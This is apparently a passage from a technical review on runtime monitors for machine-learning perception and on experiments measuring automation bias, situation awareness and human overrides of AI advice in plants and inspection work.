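Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare a monitor's effect on single images with its effect over whole runs. A car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars, and the monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly. The monitor reduced availability by 0.065 when judged image by image, but by 0.800 over whole runs, because a single alarm ended the run. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm per image would stop 89% of 220-image runs (1 − 0.99²²⁰) if the alarms were independent. Without the monitor, about eight of the 53 runs led to an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends this kind of comparison, in which researchers replay the same scenario with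 and without the monitor.

The cost of the fallback is also missing from most tests. To see why it matters, suppose every rejected runway image costs one unit, every accepted error costs k units, and the fallback is always right. Per 100 images, the costs are:

- no monitors: 20.2k
- all three monitors: 40.8 + 10.5k
- never using the model: 100

Using the monitors is better than having none if k is above 4.2, and better than abandoning the model if k is below 5.6. Below this range, the operator of the aircraft should trust the model without monitors, and above it, the operator should not use the model. For the model monitor alone, the range is wider, from 2.7 to 5.5. In safety-critical work, an undetected error is usually far more than five times as bad as a rejection, so monitors of this quality do not make such a model worth using.

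A fallback can also be unsafe. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that must choose an emergency landing zone. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored the candidates separately, but only about a third when they compared the places where the drone would come down, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left the drone with a worse one.

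Researchers can only test faults that they think of. Two of the runway corruptions, brightness and defocus blur, directly alter properties that the familiarity monitor measures, so its results on them probably overstate how well it would detect unexpected faults. Its poor result on frosted blur is a better guide.

Finally, a test usually ends when the monitor rejects an image, but in a plant someone then has to deal with it. The three runway monitors together rejected 48% of the model's errors and 39% of its correct answers. At the inspection station, where the model makes about 208 errors in 20,000 parts, the same rates would send about 7,800 parts a day to the operator, and the model would have misjudged only about 100 of them. At 30 seconds each, these parts would take 65 hours of work a day. Photographs from a fixed camera vary much less than images of 79 runways, so a monitor at the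 station would probably reject fewer correct answers. But errors are much rarer there, which makes it harder to keep the share of false alarms low.

### When a monitor is worth having

Per-input monitors can still be useful despite these results. A conditions monitor needs few resources, can be verified, and keeps the model within the conditions that its safety evidence covers. A familiarity monitor can stop a system whose camera has failed, even if it is poor at finding individual errors. In the rail experiment, adding the map of known signals allowed a train that previously could not move to complete most runs safely, but 17% of runs were unsafe, which is far too many for a railway.

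Monitors are most attractive when the fallback is nearly as good as the model. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026), a learned controller runs a simulated power network, and a conventional optimisation program takes over when the controller is too uncertain about its own action. A false alarm therefore mainly makes control slower and more cautious. At the inspection station, a monitor that caught half of the model's errors and rejected only 1% of its correct answers would send about 300 parts a day to the operator, which one person could handle. The model would have been wrong about a third of them.

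A monitor's acceptance of an output is not enough to show in an assurance case that the output is correct. In the runway test, the output was wrong for more than one in six accepted images, and Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. The assurance case also needs a measured error rate for accepted outputs, which a plant can estimate from seeded defects and random audits. The plant should also measure the error rate among rejected parts. If it is no higher than among accepted parts, the monitor is selecting no better than chance.

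## Experiments with people who work with AI support

A per-input monitor usually passes doubtful cases to a person. This makes the inspection station safer only if that person catches the model's errors. An operator who agrees with whatever the screen shows adds cost without adding protection. Researchers can test in experiments whether people catch the errors, because they know the correct answers and control the advice each participant sees.

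### Three ways that support can weaken an operator

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. The idea comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down an engine that was not on fire. Cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

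In a later study, Mosier's group distinguished two kinds of error. An error of commission means following a wrong recommendation, as those pilots did. An error of omission means failing to act because the system gave no warning. At the inspection station, an operator makes an error of commission by scrapping a sound part that the screen marks as defective, and an error of omission by leaving a visibly cracked part on the belt because the screen shows no warning.

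An error counts as automation bias only if the person could have known better. If dust on the lens hides a crack and the operator sees only the photograph, accepting the part is a mistake but not automation bias. An experiment on automation bias must therefore give participants both wrong advice and access to evidence that contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak if the person never consults that evidence, and strong if the person sees it and still follows the system. The two forms probably need different remedies, since more time per case might help an operator who doesn't check the evidence but would do little for one who checks it and still defers to the system.

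Besides relying too much on automated advice, people also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice that is better than their own judgment, often after seeing the system fail. Measuring only how often a plant's operators agree with the AI does not show whether they agree in the right cases.

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the process is doing and what it will do next. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in the 1990s: perception, comprehension and projection. An operator might notice that the pressure in a tank is falling, understand that the nitrogen supply has failed, and expect the tank to collapse within minutes. An operator who follows AI advice can take the right action without any situation awareness, but is then poorly prepared when the advice stops or is wrong.

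The third concern is that people may lose the ability to work without AI support. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer use, while automation leaves them with the situations that demand the most skill. This matters for any plant that relies on manual work as a fallback.

### A simulated chemical plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in a simulated control room. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them in a master's programme in chemical engineering. All had written procedures on a screen, and 25 also had a box with AI suggestions.

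Each participant faced three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump power. The hardest fault began with a failed temperature control and led to a flood of alarms, during which the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating.

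The advice came from two components. A probability model of the process predicted its state minute by minute for the next ten minutes and chose the action a with the highest expected value:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | observations)

Here h is a possible state or outcome, P is its probability given the observations, and U is the value of taking action a if h is true. This model recommended a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. A second component, trained by trial and error, then proposed an exact setting, such as 5.6. The screen showed that setting only if it was within the recommended range, which applies the logic of the Simplex architecture to advice.

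The table shows mean times for 21 people in each group. Reaction time ends when the participant switches the failed control to manual, and response time ends when they make the required adjustment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.

| Fault | Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Reaction | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
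| Pressure control | Response | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | Response | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Alarm flood | Reaction | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Alarm flood | Response | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The AI clearly sped up reactions to the two simpler faults. In the alarm flood, where operators most need help, the differences were not statistically significant. With so few participants, it remains unclear whether the AI helped there.

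Part of the gain probably came from an earlier warning. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain that the suggestion box could show the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. A conventional alarm set to sound earlier might have saved some of the same time, but no group had one.

Mean times are also a poor basis for a safety claim, because a plant that relies on an operator as the fallback has to allow for slow responses as well as typical ones. In the pressure fault, participants had seven minutes from the first alarm to stop a pressure switch from tripping. The AI group took 259 seconds on average to set the valve, but the standard deviation was 170 seconds, so the slowest participants probably had little or no margin.

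Faster action did not clearly lead to a better outcome. Abbas and colleagues report that the two groups recovered the plant at nearly the same rate and that the consequences were nearly equal in severity.

The evidence for reduced workload is weaker than the abstract suggests. After each fault, participants rated their workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Only frustration was significantly lower with AI, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 in two tests. The overall workload index did not differ. With six scales, the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, so even the result for frustration could be due to chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also cite a lower heart rate in the AI group, but that comparison included only 31 people, gave borderline results (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.09 in another), and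 did not adjust for differences between individuals.

### Whether the AI made participants less aware

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, participants rated ten aspects of the situation and their own attention, such as how complex the situation was and how much spare mental capacity they had. None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups. During the fault, an observer asked three questions about what was happening, and the AI group scored significantly lower on these.

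Live questions are usually the better measure, because people do not know what they have missed. However, the two groups did not take the same test. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions. The observer asked people without AI which alarm they should check first and why, but asked people with AI what the system's message was about. The timing also differed. Many participants answered at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, while questions for the AI group began as early as the second minute, when participants had seen less of the fault develop.

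One part of the result is harder to dismiss because the last question, about what would change in the plant after the participant's action, appears in only one wording. The AI group also scored lower on the scale that seems to correspond to this question. This fits the concern that people can carry out good advice without being able to predict its effect, although the difference in timing remains a possible explanation.

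The results of Abbas and colleagues are consistent with this finding, although their abstract and conclusion say that the AI increased situation awareness. The AI group scored lower on both the live questions and the self-ratings, and they acknowledge this lower awareness in their discussion. The positive claim may come from a comparison within the AI group, where people who followed the recommendations more closely had higher awareness. That does not show that the advice raised awareness, since people who understood the process better may have found the advice easier to follow.

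The two papers almost certainly describe the same people. Both report groups of 23 and 25 and use the same simulator and faults, although Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the parent experiment, in which 92 people worked in four groups. The third group had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same procedures plus AI. The workload table of Mietkiewicz and colleagues uses the labels G3 and G4, although the rest of their paper calls the groups G1 and G2. Other publications also draw on this experiment, including *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which uses plant logs to predict whether operators will respond correctly. All these publications together count as one experiment with about 48 relevant participants.

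The observers' notes help to explain the mixed results. Many participants who had AI support preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Several did not notice the suggestions at first. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. The group averages therefore combine people who relied on the AI's advice with people who hardly used it. Amazu and colleagues recommend showing suggestions only when an operator asks for them. They base this recommendation on their observations and did not compare such a design with the one they tested.

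The experiment also cannot measure automation bias, because no participants received deliberately wrong advice. Lower awareness suggests they might have been slow to notice an error, but only a test with errors could establish that.

Research on nuclear control rooms has a similar gap. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment with 32 graduate students in which a support system that helped identify the right procedure cut both errors and decision time by 25%. The system used fixed rules instead of a learned model, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that the experiment did not measure situation awareness.

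### Inspectors in an electronics factory

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested experienced workers on the kind of task they do in their jobs, with support from an AI that was sometimes wrong. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years of experience each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards. Next to each image, they saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. One randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting where on the board the AI had detected a possible defect.

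Workers who saw heatmaps found 93.0% of the defective boards, compared with 82.0% for those who saw only the score. Balanced accuracy was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

The published percentages also show where the errors came from. The AI was wrong on five of the 200 images: it missed two of the 28 defective boards and flagged three of the 172 good ones. For an average worker, the results amount to these counts:

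| Per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI outputs overruled, of 195 | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Wrong AI outputs accepted, of 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Defective boards passed as good, of 28 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Workers who saw only the score made about 13 errors each, and about 95% of these came from overruling the AI when it was right. If they had always followed the AI, they would have made five. In this experiment, algorithm aversion caused far more errors than automation bias, and the heatmaps helped mainly by reducing algorithm aversion. With heatmaps, workers made about three errors each, fewer than the AI alone. This is probably because a heatmap shows workers where to look, so they can quickly check whether a component is missing.

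The heatmaps also helped when the AI was wrong. Workers overruled 96.9% of the wrong outputs with heatmaps and 86.4% without. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only five images, two of which were missed defects, so it is weak evidence of how workers would handle a model that had begun to miss a different kind of crack.

The conditions also made it easier for workers to stay attentive. Defects made up 14% of the images, so a worker saw one about every 35 seconds. On a line with 1% defects, 200 images would contain two. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that the high defect rate may have changed what the workers expected, but argue that it affected both groups equally. That supports the comparison between the groups, but detection rates could be lower on a real line, where defects are rare.

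Two more workers took part and approved every board. The researchers excluded them for obvious misbehaviour, but the main findings also held with them included. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of heatmaps, but monitoring in a plant should identify inspectors who approve everything.

The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the AI improved on ordinary inspection. People deciding whether to install such a system in a plant need that comparison too.

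### When explanations increase agreement with errors

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the share of lesions found stayed at 90.4%.

With heatmaps, the radiologists followed correct AI outputs more often, 82.1% of the time compared with 72.4% without them. They also overruled wrong outputs less often, 50.8% of the time compared with 57.7%. The researchers report no significance test for the second difference, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the heatmaps made the radiologists more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. On average, they accepted about four more of the 45 correct outputs and about 0.3 more of the five wrong ones. The overall result improved because the AI was right far more often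 than it was wrong.

This balance would shift if the AI became less accurate. An explanation that mainly increases agreement is useful while the model is accurate but harmful once it has drifted, whereas one that helps people check the output should keep some of its value. The results of the two tasks may differ because a missing component is obvious once someone looks at the right spot, while a faint shadow on an X-ray remains ambiguous even when a heatmap points to it.

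Other studies show smaller benefits. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Its participants also saw deliberately biased explanations, which may have reduced their trust in the genuine ones. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand had higher situation awareness. This is only a correlation, because the experiment did not assign participants to better or worse explanations.

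*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. In five of those nine studies, the participants were paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

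This is only partly reassuring for industry. Plant operators' expertise in their own task should help, but an inspector near the end of a shift, with a quota to meet and a model that has been right all week, may have little incentive to check its output. In that respect, the inspector may be more like the hurried online worker than the expert in a 35-minute experiment.

### Training and experience

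Professional training seems to reduce automation bias in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to reduce these rejections as much. The Siemens workers who saw only a score also wrongly rejected the AI more often than they wrongly accepted it, though results from military cadets may not apply to plant operators.

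However, experience does not reliably protect people from errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of mammogram readings in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. In Mosier's later study of pilots, those with more experience were more prone to errors of omission. Long experience with a reliable system may teach people to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no warning.

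Automation bias also depends on how a system presents its advice. According to a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, people show more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis, and when it does not indicate how confident it is in each case. The formaldehyde system recommended specific actions and settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A plant therefore cannot use an error rate from another workplace in its own safety case. It has to test its own operators with its own screens and include wrong advice in the test.

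### What short experiments can show about months of work

The formaldehyde participants had an hour of training and about an hour of testing, and every session contained a fault. The Siemens workers inspected boards for at most 35 minutes. Such experiments can show whether people understand a new screen, how quickly they act on it and whether a heatmap helps them at first, but not what happens after the AI has been right for six months. People may come to trust it too much, ignore its warnings, or learn which of its outputs to doubt.

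Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose measuring four effects, which an invented example from the inspection station can illustrate. Suppose the share of defects that inspectors find depends on their history with the AI:

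| History | Defects found |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 80% |
| Have AI today for the first time | 92% |
| Have had AI for six months and have it today | 86% |
| Had AI for six months but not today | 74% |

The immediate effect is the benefit on first use, 92 − 80 = 12 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change with long use, 86 − 92 = −6 points. Their sum is the global effect, 86 − 80 = 6 points, which is what the plant gains after six months. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. Here it is 74 − 80 = −6 points, a loss of unaided skill.

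A half-day experiment with newcomers would measure only the immediate effect, which is twice the lasting benefit. It would not measure the skilling effect, which a plant needs to know if its fallback is manual inspection. In this example, inspectors who take over after six months miss 26% of defects, compared with 20% if the plant had never installed the AI.

Running the trial for longer does not solve the problem. Many trials switch the AI on and off at random from one case to the next, so each person works both with and without it. If this irregular use changed people as much as constant use does, the trial would compare 86% with the AI to 74% without it and report a benefit of 12 points. This would overstate the true benefit of 6 points, because the unaided cases would come from people whose skill had declined.

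Wang and Baiocchi instead assign each person to a schedule. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some receive it at staggered dates and others lose it at staggered dates. Researchers can therefore compare new users with long-term users on the same day, and people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. This design gives less precise estimates, and a single plant may have too few inspectors for all the groups.

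Two of the design's assumptions are hard to meet in a factory. The first is that one person's decisions do not depend on whether colleagues have the AI, but inspectors on the same shift talk about what the system gets wrong. The second is that the AI stays the same throughout the trial. If the lamp ages or an engineer retrains the model, a fall in the number of defects found could come from the people or from the AI. Researchers could separate the two by periodically testing every group on stored images with stored AI scores, some of them wrong. Each test would need new images of similar difficulty, since people remember the ones they have seen.

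Even a long trial may contain too few AI errors to measure automation bias. If an inspector sees 400 uncertain parts a day and the AI's recommendation is wrong on 1% of them, researchers have four chances a day to observe whether the inspector overrules it, which is enough over several months. A control-room assistant that gives wrong advice twice a year provides almost none. To study such a system, researchers have to create the wrong advice in a simulator, where operators know they are being tested and probably expect something to go wrong.

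## Measuring the interaction between people and AI from operating records

Most experiments end after an hour or two, but a plant's computers can record what operators do with AI advice on every shift for years. These records come from ordinary work, with tired people and real parts. However, nobody controlled the advice as they would in an experiment, and the records lack most of the correct answers, so simple counts can mislead.

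### What to record

Suppose the screen at the inspection station shows each uncertain part's photograph, its defect score and a recommendation to pass or reject it. The plant can keep six records for each case:

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown | What advice the operator had | An engineer who recalculates it later may get a different answer |
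| Time to respond | Whether the operator had time to look | A quick answer may mean an easy case, and a slow one a phone call |
| Screens opened | Whether the operator consulted other evidence | Paper drawings and the part itself leave no trace |
| Acceptance or override | Whether the operator followed the advice | The software may count a case that timed out as accepted |
| Reason given | What the operator knew that the AI did not | Busy people choose the first reason on the menu |
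| Later outcome | Whether the decision was right | It arrives late or never |

The record of which screens an inspector opened helps separate the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. An inspector who accepts a wrong recommendation without enlarging the photograph probably never saw the crack. An inspector who enlarged it and still accepted the recommendation may have deferred to the AI.

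If the AI recommends a quantity, the log should also record the size of each change. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises research that included about 575,000 observations from a retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to errors from AI systems and made larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly. A plant that only counted overrides could miss these larger adjustments.

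Process plants already hold much of this data. *Managing the unexpected* notes that they log manual interventions in a historian, a database of process data, but rarely analyse them. The way one gas producer had recorded its data made it hard to extract meaningful measures of behaviour.

### Time stamps and joins

The six records usually sit in separate systems, and matching them by time alone is unreliable. If the screen's clock runs six seconds behind the clock of the server that stores decisions, an inspector who answers in four seconds appears to have taken ten. If the screen's clock runs six seconds ahead, the decision appears to come two seconds before the recommendation. The plant should therefore timestamp the recommendation and the decision from one clock and give each recommendation a unique number that every later record repeats.

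The log should also store the recommendation exactly as the screen showed it, along with the model version. If an engineer reconstructs old recommendations with a retrained model, some that the inspector accepted will look like overrides.

Response times also depend on when timing starts. The simulator experiment reported in *Managing the unexpected* measured them from the moment the software introduced the fault, 60 seconds into the session. In a real plant nobody knows that moment, so timing has to start when the alarm or recommendation appears. These times exclude the period when the fault developed unnoticed, so they cannot be compared with the simulator times.

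Outcomes are the hardest records to join because they are not missing at random. If an inspector wrongly passes a cracked part, a customer may complain, and the plant can use the serial number to find the decision. If the inspector overrides a recommendation to pass and scraps the part, nobody learns whether it was cracked unless someone examines the scrap. A file built from complaints would contain some of the inspector's mistakes and none of the successes. The plant therefore needs to examine a random sample of both passed and scrapped parts.

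### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong, and each overrides 50 of them.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 880 | 855 |
| Right advice overridden | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70 | 95 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 30 | 5 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 90 | 140 |

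The AI alone would make 100 errors. A and B override its advice equally often, but A reduces the number of errors and B increases it. B overrides 5% of the right advice and 5% of the wrong advice, the same as would be expected from choosing cases at random.

These totals assume that overriding wrong advice leads to the right result. That is true when the only choices are pass and reject, but an operator who overrides a wrong temperature setting may choose another wrong one. If that happened in ten of A's 30 justified overrides, A would also make 100 errors and add nothing.

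*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. As rates, they are:

overreliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

underreliance = right advice overridden / all right advice

A's overreliance is 70/100 = 70% and B's is 95%. A's underreliance is 20/900 = 2.2% and B's is 5%. Both rates are needed because an operator who accepts everything has zero underreliance and makes 100 errors, fewer than B. The review does not count this as appropriate reliance, since such an operator is merely complying with the system.

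An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that people can make more errors than the AI they supervise. The AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If every justified override gave the right answer, participants were wrong in 36.1% of trials, compared with 25% for the AI alone. Between two of the experiment's conditions, underreliance (overriding correct advice) fell from 32.2% to 22.6%, while overreliance (accepting wrong advice) rose from 56.2% to 64.6%, so participants became more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad.

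Some of the wrong advice that operators accept does no harm, because they would have made the same mistake without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts overreliance only when a person first decides correctly, then sees wrong advice and changes the decision. If A would have misjudged 40 of the 70 accepted errors without advice, the advice misled A in only 30 cases. To measure this, the plant has to hide the recommendation until the inspector has made a first decision. That takes extra time and changes how people work, so it is more practical for a small sample of cases than for a whole shift. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another approach, which skips the separate rates and compares the joint accuracy of person and AI with that of the person alone. A plant can do this only if some inspectors still work without the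 AI.

### How many cases to check

The plant can recheck only the overrides to judge whether an operator improves on the AI. When there are two choices, an operator improves on the AI if its advice was wrong in more than half of the overrides. That share is 60% for operator A and 10% for operator B, so in a random sample of 20 overrides from each, a second inspector would find about 12 justified ones for A and two for B.

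Measuring overreliance takes far more work because inspectors have to find the wrong recommendations among those the operators accepted. Operators A and B each accepted 950 recommendations, of which 7.4% were wrong for A and 10% for B. Inspectors would have to recheck about 1,800 accepted cases from each operator to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

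### Predicting failed alarm responses

*Managing the unexpected*, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues published in August 2025, tests whether records like these can predict an operator's success. It analyses 87 of the 92 participants across all four groups of the formaldehyde experiment. Besides the groups with on-screen procedures and with AI advice, there were two with paper procedures, one of which had prioritised alarms.

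From the simulator's logs, the researchers extracted measures that a real control room could collect without cameras or sensors on the operator. These included the number of alarms, how many the participant acknowledged, how many process displays the participant opened, and the reaction and response times. They then fitted two models. Logistic regression adds up weighted measures and converts the sum into a probability of failure:

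P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

Here each x is a measure and each β is its weight. The other model was a Bayesian network, which represents how the measures depend on one another and can still give a prediction when some of them are missing.

The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly and the logistic regression 86%. In both, the number of alarms and the type of fault were the strongest predictors, and the number of displays opened and the response time also helped. The network also used the number of acknowledged alarms, while the regression gave more weight to the type of support. Reaction time did not help either model, although the AI had its clearest effect on that measure. Adding questionnaires about workload and awareness did not improve the regression, which then classified 84% correctly. This is encouraging because plants cannot hand out questionnaires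 during an emergency.

Most of this accuracy could be achieved without the behavioural records. About 72% of the test cases were successes, so a model that always predicted success would be right that often. Knowing the type of fault would improve the predictions further, because almost everyone handled the pressure fault and most people failed in the alarm flood. Based on the network's probabilities, a model that predicted failure in every alarm flood and success otherwise would be right about 82% of the time. The behavioural records therefore added roughly four to seven percentage points of accuracy.

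Some of the measures also partly reflect the outcome they are used to predict. The researchers counted alarms over the whole session, and a participant who is losing control of the plant sets off more alarms. In the alarm flood, "response time" meant the time of the last action before the reactor temperature spiked, which is closer to a measure of how long the participant avoided failure. The models therefore partly detect failures that are already under way. An early warning would have to use only data from, say, the first two minutes.

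The two models also rank the three types of support in opposite orders for the alarm flood. The network gives a 52% chance of success with prioritised alarms and paper procedures, 36% with on-screen procedures and 31% with AI advice. The regression gives 38%, 43% and 45% respectively. The differences in actual failure rates between these neighbouring groups were not statistically significant, so a plant should not choose a support system on this evidence.

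The participants, mostly students, faced only prepared faults that began at a known time. Real operators know their plant better, face unplanned faults, and spend most of their time with no fault. A plant could reuse the list of measures but would have to fit the weights to its own records, which may contain very few failures.

### What overrides reveal about the algorithm

Overrides can contain information about the algorithm as well as about the people using it. At the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. They sometimes did so because they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, and sometimes because they were unable or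 unwilling to follow the instructions precisely. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives the example of an order with many items or unusual shapes, for which the algorithm optimised the use of space but overlooked how hard the box was to pack.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box, and had the algorithm recommend a larger one from the start, rather than trying to make packers more obedient. For two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, in an experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the orders the model had flagged, the share that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The shorter packing time is better evidence that the new algorithm helped, because overrides would almost have to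 fall once the algorithm recommended what packers were going to do anyway.

Another randomised experiment, reported in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), measured whether overrides helped the business. It studied 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company whose AI decides how much of each product to restock. One group could not override the AI, another could override it freely, and a third could reduce the recommended quantity for at most two products per machine. Compared with no overrides, free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, inventory fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall, because workers chose more carefully which products to override. The workers evidently knew things that the AI did not, but when they could override it freely, their worse decisions cancelled some of the benefit.

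Such a limit would be dangerous where an override prevents an accident, since an operator must always be allowed to stop a machine. The design of the experiment is more widely useful than the limit. Ordinary logs could not have shown the loss of sales reliably, because people tend to override unusual cases, which turn out differently anyway. Zhao and colleagues could measure the effect because permission to override was assigned at random.

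Random assignment also addresses a complaint inside Amazon about software that recommends how many people should work in each area of a warehouse. HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, quotes a claim from an internal document that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing it. Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results with other shifts. Managers said that the software withdrew staff after brief dips in package numbers, although the work could return minutes later. Amazon could check this in the warehouse's records, which show how soon the volume recovered after each override. Amazon told Business Insider that it was testing the software at a small number of US sites and that managers still made the final decisions.

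Operators may also override advice for reasons unrelated to whether it was correct. In a field experiment with vending machines in Japan, described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), workers were unwilling to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, even though they had an incentive to increase sales. The main reason they gave was the extra work. A menu of override reasons should therefore include "correct but impractical" as well as "wrong".

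Free-text notes can capture knowledge that preset menu options don't cover. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, found that craft workers overruled AI forecasts partly because of what they could sense on the spot. An inspector who writes "burr, can feel it with a fingernail" has identified a defect that the camera cannot see. Outside industry, *Better Together?* (2025) analysed the discussion notes of child protection workers. Those with access to an algorithm's score paid more attention to information that complemented the data behind the score. The differences in wording were slight, so a plant would probably need many notes to find such a pattern.

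### Seeded tests of operators

Airports have long measured baggage screeners' performance by inserting cases with known answers into their normal work. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected item, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. The screener then examines the same bag again without the added image, so a test doesn't hide a real threat.

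Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from weak ones, since some images are much harder than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

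reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a reliability of r = 0.7, doubling the number of tests raises it to 1.4/1.7 = 0.82. The airport's data followed this formula closely. In the first five half-years, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Over all eight half-years, reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

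Reliability fell over the four years as screeners found more of the images. When nearly everyone scores above 90%, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and in the last half-year reaching a reliability of even 0.7 took 189 tests. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

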